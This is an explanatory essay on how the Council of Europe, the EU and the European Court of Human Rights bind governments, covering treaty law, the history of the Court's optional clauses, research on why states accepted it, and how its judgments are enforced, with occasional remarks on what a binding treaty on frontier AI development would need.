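# How European institutions bind states, and whether the same methods could bind frontier AI development

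## States, treaties and supranational bodies in Europe

Since 1949 European governments have built institutions that can overrule them. Most belong to the Council of Europe or the European Union (EU). Some are supranational bodies, meaning their decisions bind member states even when a government disagrees. Elsewhere in international affairs, a government can normally block a decision it dislikes or stay out of it. Rules on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would raise a similar problem, because they would have to hold governments to promises that some would later want to break.

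### Two organisations with similar names

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and works on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It acts mainly by drawing up treaties, of which it counts more than 200. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The EU has 27 member states with about 450 million inhabitants, and it acts mainly by passing laws. All 27 also belong to the Council of Europe. People often confuse the two organisations, and according to Law & Religion UK's *The CJEU and the ECtHR* (2023), politicians do so most. The distinction matters for the United Kingdom, which left the EU on 31 January 2020 but stayed in the Council of Europe, so the human rights court in Strasbourg can still rule against it.

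At the Council of Europe, foreign ministers or their ambassadors meet as the Committee of Ministers, which takes the main decisions and supervises how states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of 306 members of national parliaments, elects the Court's judges. The Court has the final say on what the Convention means, and its judgments bind the state concerned. A Secretary General runs the organisation and keeps the official record of who has joined each treaty.

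The EU has seven institutions, according to the European Union's *Set-up and location*. The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, sets the general direction but does not pass ordinary laws. The European Commission proposes laws and checks that states apply them. National ministers, meeting as the Council of the European Union, adopt the laws jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg rules on what EU law means and whether states have obeyed it. The European Central Bank and the European Court of Auditors deal with money. The Council of Europe, despite its similar name, is not part of the EU.

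The main difference in how the organisations bind governments is what happens to a government that loses a vote. According to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms, the Committee of Ministers adopts the text of a treaty by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided these are also a majority of all the representatives. A government that voted against the text can then decline to sign it.

As a result, treaty coverage is uneven. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 of its members have joined the treaty on protecting children from sexual abuse. The Istanbul Convention on violence against women has 45 European signatories, but only 37 countries have ratified it. The European Social Charter, on economic and social rights, has 42 member states as parties, but just 16 countries accept its procedure for collective complaints about breaches. That procedure works much like an optional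 clause, a treaty provision that binds only the parties that separately declare they accept it. States outside Europe can also join many of the treaties. The convention on cybercrime covers 68 countries, including the United States, Australia and Japan.

EU laws leave states much less choice. Most need only a qualified majority in the Council, meaning a set share of governments and population, so a government can lose the vote and still have to obey. *European Union regulations*, a summary in the EU's EUR-Lex database of law, notes that some regulations do not apply everywhere because certain states have opt-outs. Outside those opt-outs, a government that finds EU law as a whole intolerable has to take its country out of the EU.

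### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The general rules on treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. By signing, it declares that it intends to become a party, but it is not normally bound by the treaty's terms yet. Under Article 18, it must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratification, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. Ratification is the formal act by which the state becomes bound, and in many countries parliament has to approve it first. A state that neither negotiated nor signed the treaty can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

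A government that signs a treaty does not have to ratify it. The Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009) sets no time limit for ratifying after signature, so a state can leave a signed treaty unratified for years without consequence. If a state ratifies a treaty that is already in force, the treaty usually takes effect for that state about three months later. The state must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its national law to excuse a failure to do so (Articles 26 and 27 of the United Nations convention). A new government inherits these duties even if it campaigned against them. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for states that have not consented to it.

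A state can limit what it accepts in a treaty by making a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or modifies the effect of particular provisions for itself. The state must make the reservation no later than ratification, and the Council of Europe allows it to narrow the reservation afterwards but not to widen it. Some treaties forbid reservations. Where a treaty has no rule on them, a reservation is impermissible if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The other parties get the same relief in their dealings with the reserving state. This is a real disadvantage for that state when the parties are trading partners, but hardly any disadvantage in a human rights treaty, because the duties are mostly owed to people at home.

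A protocol is a further treaty that adds to or amends the main one. Unless the main treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A treaty can therefore grow over decades, but it tends to do so unevenly, because the states with most to lose from a new duty can stay on the old version.

Withdrawal depends first on the treaty's own terms. The Council of Europe's modernised data-protection convention allows no reservations, but a party may leave at any time, with effect from the first day of the month after a six-month notice period. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it requires twelve months' notice. A government can also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee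 the change, and the change removes an essential basis of their consent and radically transforms the duties still to be performed.

A state can also lose its membership against its will. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia's rights of representation in the Council of Europe on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and excluded Russia on 16 March.

### What framework conventions and directives leave to governments

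A framework convention is legally a treaty like any other, but it sets general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later protocols. An ordinary convention, by contrast, can contain a rule that a court applies as it stands, such as the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, which dates from the 1990s, sets objectives for states but leaves them some discretion. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters chose these "programme-type provisions", which are not directly applicable, because situations varied widely between countries. The drafters also did not define "national minority".

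The Council of Europe chose the same form for its AI treaty, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024. Many of its articles require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state may meet these requirements with laws it already had. The preamble to the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft allowed for further instruments to supplement the treaty. Such loose wording makes it easier for states to join, but harder to prove that one of them has broken the agreement.

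Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines a similar pair of instruments in EU law (European Union (2012)). A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in all member states, without national legislation. A directive binds states only as to the result, and each state has to write its own law to achieve it. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the rules against roaming charges for people travelling within the EU as an example of a regulation. The EU built most of its single market with directives, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The types of European legislative acts*. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it can place duties on companies without 27 national parliaments first having to pass their own laws.

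A directive resembles a framework convention in that both set an aim and let governments choose the means, but they are enforced differently. If a state carries out a directive late or badly, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, and under the rule of direct effect, individuals can rely on some provisions of EU law in national courts. The AI convention has a follow-up mechanism among its parties but no court of its own.

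### Why governments agree, why they comply and what they leave out

It helps to ask separately why a government accepted outside control, what makes it comply, and what it kept out of the agreement, because the answers can be unrelated. A government may join for the prestige and later find that judges hold it to the text. Or it may comply fully because its negotiators removed every term that would have hurt its interests.

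Ordinary treaty law does little to enforce compliance. The main remedy, in Article 60 of the United Nations convention, is that the other parties may suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. This threat is reasonable in a trade deal but makes no sense for human rights, since no government would punish a neighbour by mistreating its own citizens. This is one reason why a human rights treaty needs a court or something like it. Article 60 also lets any party suspend its own performance of a treaty in which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and an agreement to hold back the training of powerful AI models would probably be another. Such an agreement could collapse quickly after one serious violation.

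The Statute of the Council of Europe excludes national defence from the organisation's scope, and the Council of Europe explains that its AI convention copies that wording. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.

There are four main explanations for why governments agree to be bound. Human rights courts are the puzzling case, because they judge how a government treats its own citizens and it is not clear what the government gets in return. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, argued that a government that fears what its successors might do uses an international commitment to lock in its policy. If so, new and insecure democracies should be keener on enforceable rights than old and stable ones. He tested this prediction on the founding of the European Convention.

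Another explanation is that states need a neutral body to oversee agreements that benefit them all. Every government may gain if all of them open their markets, but each would gain a little more by cheating while the others complied. A body that can detect cheating and rule on it makes the agreement worth joining.

Stronger states can also coerce or entice weaker ones into accepting rules, an approach that Moravcsik labels "realist". In Europe the usual tool is conditionality, which makes membership, market access or money depend on accepting or obeying rules.

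The remaining explanation is that norms spread, as officials, lawyers and campaigners persuade one another across borders until a government comes to believe that the rule is right, or at least that refusing it would be embarrassing. This is hard to test, because governments with other motives often use the same language.

These explanations are compatible, and the parties to a single treaty may have joined for different reasons. But their main reason for joining affects how much it matters if another state stays out. A government that wants to bind its successors can do so even without a large neighbour's participation. If governments were attracted by mutual restraint, the absence of one important state may be enough to remove the treaty's appeal.

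### What binding rules on frontier development would require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company trains such a model with large amounts of computing power, tests it, may use it internally, and may later sell access to it. Binding rules on frontier development would need to apply during training and internal use as well as at sale.

Product law mostly applies when a product is sold or used. A Commission proposal of June 2025, available on EU Monitor, describes the AI Act as harmonising the rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it "remains an open question" whether the Act covers internal deployment, in which a developer makes a model or system available for use within its own organisation.

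The AI convention's drafters wanted to cover every activity from the design of a system to its retirement, including model building. But they exempted research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Rules that start to apply when a system is sold can, to some extent, govern how it was developed. The Council of Europe explains that a system that emerges from exempt research must in principle comply once it becomes available, including in its design and development. A legislature could also make access to its market depend on how a company trained its model. These rules would do little to constrain a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it for its own research.

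Under the law of treaties, a treaty binds states, so one on frontier development would have to oblige each party to impose duties on the developers within its territory. The AI convention does not go that far, because it lets a state address private-sector risks through other measures, including voluntary ones. The treaty would also need the consent of the states where the developers work, and most of the leading developers work outside the EU. It would also have to be harder to leave than a treaty that requires only six months' notice. Such a short notice period may do little damage to a data-protection treaty, but under a frontier AI treaty a government could give notice just as a domestic developer came close to an advantage that the other parties had agreed to forgo.

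## How governments accepted the European Court of Human Rights

European governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights in Rome on 4 November 1950, and it came into force in 1953. It protects civil and political rights for everyone under a member state's authority, including foreigners. Today a person whose rights a member state has violated can take that state to an international court. But in 1950 a government could ratify the Convention without accepting individual complaints or the court's jurisdiction. These two provisions gave the treaty its force, and they stayed optional until 1998.

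### The bargain of 1950

Under old Article 25, a state could make a declaration allowing individuals and groups to complain about it to the European Commission of Human Rights. This body, unrelated to the EU's Commission, screened and investigated complaints and sought settlements. Under old Article 46, a state could accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, meaning the Court could hear cases against it without its consent to each one. The Commission could then refer a case to the Court.

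A government that made neither declaration had little to fear. Only another government could bring a complaint against it, and the Committee of Ministers, not judges, would decide it. Governments rarely complain about each other. In nearly half a century they did so 13 times, while individuals and groups submitted 117,169 complaints, according to figures from the legal historian Brian Simpson cited in *Britain and the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Regime* (Moravcsik and Evrigenis, 2003).

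The Convention grew out of a September 1949 proposal by the legal committee of the Council of Europe's Consultative Assembly. The committee, under the French politician Pierre-Henri Teitgen, recommended a new organisation to make sure that states respected human rights. When governments negotiated in the first half of 1950, France, Italy and several others wanted individual petition and compulsory jurisdiction to bind every party, but the United Kingdom refused. Moravcsik reports that Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told his negotiators to veto any mandatory right of petition "even if it [means] being in a minority of one". Once the negotiators had made both provisions optional, the British Cabinet agreed unanimously to sign. The government also sought a clause letting any state withdraw on six months' notice, because the lord chancellor thought a later government might have to give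 way and accept the Court.

Governments also trimmed the list of rights. Social Democrats made sure the protection of property would not stop the state from intervening in the economy, and Christian Democrats protected private choices about family, schooling and religion. The final list was considerably narrower than any list of rights in a member state's constitution.

Optional clauses were a workable compromise because one state's refusal did little harm to the others. An Irish citizen, for example, could complain about Ireland even if Britain had not accepted the clauses.

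### From six acceptances to a compulsory Court

The Convention's rules ensured a slow start. The Commission could not take complaints from individuals until six states had accepted Article 25. Sweden did so first, on 4 February 1952, and Belgium and West Germany brought the total to six on 5 July 1955, according to dates a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1985). The Court needed eight acceptances under Article 46. It had them by 1958 and delivered its first judgment in 1960.

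There were few early cases, but one showed that even a state that had accepted neither clause had taken on more than it thought. In 1956 Greece complained to the Commission about British conduct in Cyprus, then a British colony. The United Kingdom could refuse to let individuals complain, but it could not stop another government from doing so. British officials wondered how they had committed themselves to "this wretched Covenant", as one of them called it.

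States could also accept the clauses for a limited period and then decide whether to renew. The Council of Europe's *Declarations made pursuant to former Articles 25 and 46* lists Belgium's first acceptance in July 1955 and its last, for five years, in June 1997. Andorra accepted for three years in 1996. A government that came to dislike the Court could therefore let its declaration expire without denouncing the Convention.

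The United Kingdom accepted both clauses in 1966, with individual petition dating from 14 January. Italy followed in 1973. France had argued for a compulsory system in 1950, but it accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in 1974 and individual petition only on 2 October 1981. Portugal, Spain and Greece moved faster after their dictatorships ended. Portugal accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1978 and the other two in 1979, all within about five years of the old regime's end. Turkey accepted individual petition in 1987 and the Court's jurisdiction in 1990. By the early 1990s the clauses were still formally optional, but in practice they no longer were for the older members.

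After communist rule ended in Central and Eastern Europe, many states there applied to join the Council of Europe. The Council's 1949 Statute requires members to accept the rule of law and human rights, but it predates the Convention and does not mention it, so older members had been able to delay ratifying the Convention. France, a founder member, ratified it only in 1974. By the time the applicants of the 1990s joined, the Council had made ratification a condition of membership. Most of them badly wanted to join, many as a step towards the EU.

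Formerly communist states accepted the Court quickly. Poland and Czechoslovakia did so within two years of their first parliamentary elections after communism, as the political scientist Daniel Hill notes in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*. Bulgaria accepted in September 1992, after its first openly anti-communist prime minister took office. Albania made both declarations, accepting individual petitions and the Court's jurisdiction, on 2 October 1996.

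The Council of Europe's *Protocol No. 11 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, opened for signature on 11 May 1994, removed the option. It replaced the Commission and the old part-time Court with a single permanent Court, and it required every state that ratifies the Convention to accept individual petition and compulsory jurisdiction. Its preamble mentions the growing number of applications as a main reason for the reform. Legal scholars whom Moravcsik quotes put more weight on the arrival of states with little experience of protecting human rights by law. The first three countries to ratify were Bulgaria, Slovakia and Slovenia.

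The protocol could take effect only after every party to the Convention had ratified it, so a majority could not impose the change on any government. It came into force on 1 November 1998. The older members had already accepted both clauses, so the main effect on them was that they could no longer escape the Court's jurisdiction by letting a declaration lapse. A government that wants to escape it now has to leave the Convention altogether.

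### Who wanted a binding court in 1950

Moravcsik compared his lock-in explanation with two others, each predicting different supporters. If powerful democracies had imposed the Convention on weaker states, the great powers should have led. If the most established democracies had spread the norm by persuasion, countries such as Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands should have been the keenest supporters.

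The drawback of lock-in is that judges may rule against laws that an elected parliament has properly passed. Settled democracies gain almost nothing in return, and dictatorships have no democracy to protect, so support should peak among new democracies with dangerous opponents at home. A plot of support against the strength of democracy should therefore look like an upside-down U.

Moravcsik tested the prediction on 15 governments that took part in the negotiations of 1949–50. He counted a government as a supporter only if it wanted both individual petition and compulsory jurisdiction to be mandatory. All six new democracies, where continuous democracy began between 1920 and 1950, were supporters: Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany. Of the seven countries that had been democratic since before 1920, only Belgium was a supporter, and it had initially been opposed. Denmark,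 the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom were opposed, while Luxembourg opposed some enforcement measures and abstained on others. Greece, which had just come out of a civil war, and Turkey, where the army limited democracy, were also opposed.

Other explanations fit the pattern less well. Colonial powers were divided, with Britain and the Netherlands against mandatory enforcement and France and Belgium in favour. Countries that Germany had invaded were also divided, and enthusiasm for a federal Europe did not predict a government's position. Moravcsik also found no record of any government using threats or rewards to get its way. The United States was absent from the negotiations, and Britain, the strongest European power taking part, was the leading opponent.

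Supporters often talked about tyranny at home. The French Communist Party was then winning more votes than any other party in France, and Teitgen named fascism, Hitlerism and communism as the main threats to democracy. He asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international trial had followed the Fascists' murder of the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti in 1924. Most participants thought of an international ruling as an alarm that would rouse opposition inside a failing democracy. They did not expect foreign governments to rescue it.

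In a 1950 memorandum, the Foreign Office told the Cabinet that the Convention's rights matched existing British law in all but a few trivial cases. But officials objected to the nuisance of lawsuits, warning in one ministerial brief that individual petition would invite "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to sue. Moravcsik contrasts this fear of lone radicals with the French fear that the Communist Party would win an election. Britain signed anyway because it wanted stable democracies on the Continent as allies against communism, and because its diplomats thought that staying out would look almost indefensible.

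The evidence about the opponents' motives is better than the evidence about the supporters'. The confidential papers that Moravcsik used are all British. For France, Italy and West Germany he relied mostly on speeches and negotiating records, although he warns that politicians' public statements prove little about their motives. Speeches about saving democracy from extremists could come from a government trying to lock in democracy or from one that wanted a court for some other reason.

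Simpson's 2001 history of the British role partly corrects the lock-in account. Moravcsik and Evrigenis, who searched the book for evidence on the theory, report that Simpson finds it "broadly convincing" but too simple. In his account, much depended on which department handled the issue. The Foreign Office promoted human rights treaties, which affected it little because it ran no prisons or police forces. The Home Office and the Colonial Office, which would have had to live with the consequences, resisted. Simpson also thinks British politicians would probably never have ratified the Convention if they had foreseen how far it would reach into domestic affairs. Moravcsik and Evrigenis reply that Britain hardly changed its position between 1945 and 1953, supporting declarations of rights but opposing mandatory enforcement.

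Both sides are partly right about what ministers foresaw. The attempt to secure a six-month exit shows that some ministers knew what might follow, but nobody in 1950 could have expected 117,169 complaints.

### Whether lock-in decided who joined

A government gives up little by arguing for a strong court if the proposal fails. Hill criticises Moravcsik for measuring support in principle when he could have measured which states accepted the Court's authority. A government eager to bind its successors could have made both declarations as soon as it ratified, whatever its neighbours did. Moravcsik and Evrigenis make the same prediction in a footnote, assuming that a new democracy would rather bind itself alone than not at all, while an established democracy prefers to stay free. New democracies should therefore have made the declarations, and established ones should have held back.

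The table sets the positions that Moravcsik recorded against the dates in Hansard, with the later dates for Greece and Turkey added.

| State | Democracy in 1950 | Mandatory enforcement, 1949–50 | Accepted individual petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Established | Opposed | 1952 |
| Denmark | Established | Opposed | 1953 |
| Ireland | New | Supported | 1953 |
| Iceland | New | Supported | 1955 |
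| Belgium | Established | Supported (late) | 1955 |
| West Germany | New | Supported | 1955 |
| Norway | Established | Opposed | 1955 |
| Luxembourg | Established | Opposed or abstained | 1958 |
| Austria | New | Supported | 1958 |
| Netherlands | Established | Opposed | 1960 |
| United Kingdom | Established | Opposed | 1966 |
| Italy | New | Supported | 1973 |
| France | New | Supported | 1981 |
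| Greece | Unstable | Opposed | 1985 |
| Turkey | Unstable | Opposed | 1987 |

By the end of 1955, four of the seven established democracies and three of the six new ones had accepted individual petition. The first two states to accept it had both opposed making it mandatory. Italy and France were the last of the thirteen to accept, although they had the largest communist parties among the new democracies and so the most obvious reason to bind future governments. If that was their main motive, it is hard to see why they waited until the danger had largely passed.

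France's delay is less puzzling if Teitgen was thinking about Germany. Moravcsik says that Teitgen partly wanted to secure German democracy and thereby France's safety, and that Konrad Adenauer, soon to be West Germany's first chancellor, told him in 1949 that Germany needed restraining. A mandatory system would have bound West Germany from the start. When West Germany voluntarily accepted individual petition in 1955, France got much of what it wanted without binding itself. This would mean that one of the system's main supporters wanted to lock in another country's democracy, but it is a guess about motives, and checking it would require the French cabinet papers.

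In *Why Commit?*, Beth Simmons asked whether the lock-in pattern appears outside Europe. She used new data and different methods, and studied United Nations (UN) treaties rather than the European Convention. Her main case was the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers much the same rights. She scored every country for which she had data, for each year from 1976, on a scale from 0 to 6. Signing earned one point, ratifying earned two, and accepting optional extras, such as complaints from individuals, earned more. She then estimated what moved countries up the scale.

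Simmons found that old democracies committed to treaties more than new ones did, the reverse of what we would expect if new democracies used treaties for lock-in. In her main model, which covers 2,510 country-years, the coefficient was 1.39 for countries that had been democratic since the First World War and 0.38 for countries that had moved in and out of democracy, both measured against non-democracies. Two other measures, one for volatile countries in a democratic phase and one for recent gains in democracy, had no effect distinguishable from zero. Of five further UN treaties she examined, only the convention against torture fitted the lock-in prediction, and by a small margin.

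Countries made stronger commitments when others in their region had done so. This result was statistically significant in three of her four models for the Covenant and for all five other treaties. Dependence on foreign aid or loans from the International Monetary Fund made no difference, so she reads the regional effect as socialisation rather than coercion. Countries with a British-style common law system, in which judges build the law up from precedent, tended to commit less. This suggests that Britain's resistance in 1950 may have had as much to do with its legal tradition as with the age of its democracy.

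The regional effect does not show why governments followed their neighbours. Simmons acknowledges that they may have come to believe in the norm, or may only have worried about their reputation. Her choice of treaties matters even more, because the committee that oversees the Covenant cannot issue binding judgments. A government that wanted to bind its successors would therefore gain little by joining. Simmons accepts that her results do not overturn Moravcsik's finding for Europe around 1950. However, they make it unsafe to extend that finding to human rights treaties in general.

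Hill's study is the most direct test, because it compares courts with a treaty that lacks one. He took 41 Council of Europe states from 1950 to 1998 and 29 members of the Organization of American States from 1969 to 2004. The American organisation has a human rights court of its own, whose jurisdiction is still optional. For each state and year he estimated the probability that the state would accept its regional court, and dropped the state from the data once it had. In simplified form the model is

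$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{it}) = \alpha_i + \beta_1 D_{it} + \beta_2 D_{it}^2 + \gamma C_{it} + \delta T_{it}$$

where $p_{it}$ is the probability that state $i$ accepts in year $t$, $D$ is its level of democracy, $C$ marks civil conflict, $T$ counts time and $\alpha_i$ is the state's own starting point, which depends partly on whether it has a common law system. Moravcsik's upside-down U requires $\beta_2$ to be negative. Hill also ran versions that replaced the level of democracy with its change over the previous one to five years, to see whether governments join soon after a transition.

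The evidence from the Americas fits both predictions well. Uruguay accepted the Inter-American Court about seven weeks after its first civilian president following military rule took office, and Chile did so after five months. The United States, Canada and Jamaica have never accepted it, though all three have ratified the UN Covenant.

The evidence for lock-in is weaker in Europe. The squared term was negative, as the theory requires, but so uncertain that a flat relationship was hard to rule out. No dictatorship accepted the European Court, and the probability of acceptance rose with democracy and then fell only slightly among the most democratic states. The European results for recent transitions were inconclusive, and two of the five estimates ran opposite to the theory's prediction. Hill nevertheless concludes that the evidence as a whole strongly supports lock-in. That seems right for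 the Americas, but his European figures show most clearly that autocracies stay away from a court that can rule against them, which most theories would predict.

His comparison with the Covenant is more revealing. Poland, Hungary, Romania and the Soviet Union ratified the Covenant under communist rule, but the first three accepted the European Court only after they had become much more democratic. Governments evidently treat a promise differently when a court can hold them to it, which helps explain why Simmons found so little evidence of lock-in in UN treaties.

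The dates on which the post-communist states ratified the Convention do not show why they did so. These states seem to be clear cases of governments trying to bind their successors, since Lech Wałęsa in Poland and Václav Havel in Czechoslovakia had been dissidents and neither could be sure that democracy would last. But their countries also had to accept the Convention to join the Council of Europe, and a government that only wanted membership would have ratified at about the same time. Hill sees a similar problem with the acceptances after 1994, when the Council was already moving towards compulsory jurisdiction.

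Portugal, Spain and Greece are better evidence for lock-in, because the Court's jurisdiction was still optional when they accepted it. But all three also hoped to join the European Community, which gave them a reason to show that they were democratic. The safest claim is that fear of a relapse into authoritarian rule helps to explain which governments pressed for a binding court in 1950, and probably why several new democracies later accepted one.

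Lock-in does not explain why the settled democracies accepted the system. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom had little to lock in, and each had refused to make the system mandatory before accepting it. Moravcsik concedes that his theory cannot be the main explanation for the Convention's later growth, since European governments accepted more obligations as they became more confident that democracy would last. Simmons's regional effect may be part of the explanation, because refusing becomes more awkward as the number of holdouts falls. In 1950, British officials foresaw a similar pressure, expecting that once the country had signed, people at home might start pressing the government to accept the optional clauses.

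## How the human rights court's judgments are enforced and resisted

Every state that joins the European Convention on Human Rights promises in Article 46 to obey the Court's final judgments in cases against it. Since 1998 no party has been able to refuse the Court's jurisdiction, but a government can still lose a case and do little to comply. The Court has no police and, unlike the EU's Court of Justice, cannot fine a government that ignores a judgment. Even so, most governments carry out most judgments, though often slowly.

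### From judgment to closed case

A state that loses usually has to pay the applicant compensation, normally within three months of the judgment becoming final. It must also undo the harm as far as it can, for example by freeing a prisoner or reopening a trial. If a law or common practice caused the violation, the state must change it to prevent similar violations. The Court generally leaves the choice of method to the government.

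The Committee of Ministers decides whether the state has done enough, so governments check each other's compliance. The losing government sends the Committee an action plan with a timetable, and later a report on what it has done. The Committee's staff review these documents and negotiate with the ministries concerned. Campaign groups and national human rights bodies can send in their own evidence, which makes it harder to pass off a cosmetic change as a reform. Once the Committee is satisfied, it closes the case with a final resolution.

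According to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026), the Committee closed 949 cases in 2025 and received 921 new ones. At the end of the year, 3,889 cases against member states were pending. Most of them repeat a problem the Court had already identified, so the figures for leading cases, which reveal new and often structural problems, are more informative. The Committee closed 194 leading cases in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024, but the number pending still rose slightly, to 1,162. At that pace, clearing them would take about six years even if no new ones arrived.

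Of those 1,162 leading cases, 526 (about 45%) had been pending for more than five years. This percentage counts only unfinished cases, so it does not mean that governments ignore nearly half of the Court's leading judgments. Some governments were partway through expensive reforms of prisons or courts. Eight states accounted for nearly 60% of the pending leading cases.

Compensation is less of a problem, since most member states pay it on time. The Council of Europe attributes late payments mainly to Ukraine, where the war hinders payment, and Azerbaijan, which has stopped supplying information. Paying is often the easier option for a government because it costs little and leaves the offending law in place.

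Supervision by governments can be lenient, because an ambassador who presses another state hard may have to defend his or her own government at the next meeting. But it can also put pressure on a government that has lost a case, which may need the goodwill of the states questioning it.

### Why most governments comply

National courts do much of the enforcement. All the member states have made the Convention part of their own law, as the United Kingdom did with the Human Rights Act 1998, so people can rely on it before judges at home. It is much harder for a minister to ignore the country's own supreme court than to ignore criticism from a committee of diplomats. Many states also allow a person who has won in Strasbourg to have a national case reopened, so compliance becomes a routine legal matter. The Strasbourg court also seems less foreign because a judge elected in respect of the state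 concerned normally sits in cases that raise new questions.

Governments have carried out substantial reforms in this way. After the Court found that an Armenian judge had lost his post with no court able to review the decision, Armenia changed its constitution and gave an independent council the power to discipline judges. In 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament objected to a judgment on climate policy, yet the Council of Europe lists Switzerland's stronger climate legislation among the advances of 2025. Ukraine had 97 cases closed that year while at war. Part of its effort probably comes from wanting to join the EU, which expects candidates to reform their courts.

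Reputation matters too, but it is hard to say how much, because governments that care about their standing in Strasbourg also tend to have independent courts at home that would push them to comply anyway.

The Court also makes compliance easier by allowing governments a margin of appreciation, meaning some discretion in how they apply a right. The best-known statement of the doctrine is in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), a case about the British authorities' seizure of copies of a schoolbook that gave frank advice on sex. The Court found no violation of free expression. It reasoned that national authorities were in principle better placed than international judges to decide what the protection of morals required, but it kept the power to review their decision.

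The width of the margin depends on the right and the subject. It tends to be wide where European countries disagree about a moral question or where national security is at stake, and narrower where a measure affects an intimate part of someone's life. States have no margin to weigh the ban on torture against other interests. Critics object, with some justification, that the doctrine makes rights uneven and the Court's decisions hard to predict. But a court that overruled every national compromise would probably face much more disobedience. The same leniency would work badly for a limit on training AI models, because developers could move to whichever state interpreted the limit most loosely.

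### Prisoner voting in the United Kingdom

Even a country with independent courts and a long record of compliance can resist a judgment for years. In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* in 2005, the Court ruled that Britain's automatic ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the right to free elections. Parliament could have satisfied the judgment without giving every prisoner a vote, for example by letting only those with short sentences vote.

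British governments consulted, published draft bills and put off a decision. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban on prisoners voting, in a debate that was as much about who should make British law as about prisoners. Incorporating the Convention into British law did not help. A Scottish court declared in 2007 that the ban was incompatible with the Convention, but under the Human Rights Act such a declaration leaves the law in force until Parliament changes it.

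The Court found violations in further cases brought by well over a thousand prisoners but awarded them no compensation, so the government lost very little by holding out. In 2017 the government offered to let prisoners vote while on temporary release, an administrative change it expected to affect about 100 people at a time. The Committee of Ministers accepted this and closed the case in December 2018, 13 years after the judgment.

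This can hardly be called full compliance, because the statute the Court had criticised remained in force and almost everyone serving a prison sentence still could not vote. The Committee seems to have accepted a small concession to avoid a permanent dispute with a state that obeyed most other judgments. But other governments could see that a determined parliament can hold out until the Committee accepts a minor change.

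### Defiance in Azerbaijan and Türkiye

The most serious confrontations, unlike the British dispute over a law, have been about prisoners whom a government wanted to silence. The Committee of Ministers has a stronger tool for these cases, Article 46(4), which a protocol added to the Convention in 2010. It lets the Committee, by a two-thirds majority, ask the Court to rule on whether a state has failed to obey a judgment. If the Court finds that it has, the case goes back to the Committee to consider what to do. The Parliamentary Assembly had proposed daily fines, but the governments left them out of the protocol.

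The Committee first used this procedure against Azerbaijan, which had arrested Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician, in February 2013 and later sentenced him to seven years in prison. In May 2014 the Strasbourg Court found that the real purpose of his detention was to punish him for criticising the government. Azerbaijan kept him in prison anyway, and the Committee referred the case back to the Court in December 2017. An Azerbaijani court released him conditionally the following August, before the Strasbourg Court ruled. In May 2019 the Strasbourg Court found that Azerbaijan had failed in its duty to obey the 2014 judgment. Azerbaijan's supreme court quashed his conviction in 2020.

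This looks like a qualified success for the procedure. Mammadov had already served more than five years of his sentence, and the timing alone does not prove that the referral freed him. The outcome also did not make Azerbaijan a reliable participant. It has sent the Committee nothing since 18 March 2025, and its 397 pending cases make up 10% of the total for member states, according to the Council of Europe.

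Türkiye has gone further in resisting the Court. Police detained Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender, in October 2017, and prosecutors accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the Gezi Park protests of 2013. The Court ordered his immediate release in December 2019. A Turkish court acquitted him two months later, but the authorities arrested him again on different charges before he could leave prison.

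The Committee began Article 46(4) proceedings in February 2022. That April an Istanbul court sentenced him to life without parole, and in July the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation with 17 judges, found Türkiye in breach. According to *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber’s judgment*, published by the Turkish news site Bianet, the judges concluded that the later charges rested on no substantially new facts and that the authorities had mostly reclassified the old accusations.

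Kavala stayed in prison and brought a second application. On 25 August 2026 the European Court of Human Rights (2026) found by 15 votes to 2 that he had suffered a flagrant denial of justice. It declared his conviction null and void under Convention law and ordered Türkiye to release him at the earliest possible date, but only a Turkish authority can carry out that order.

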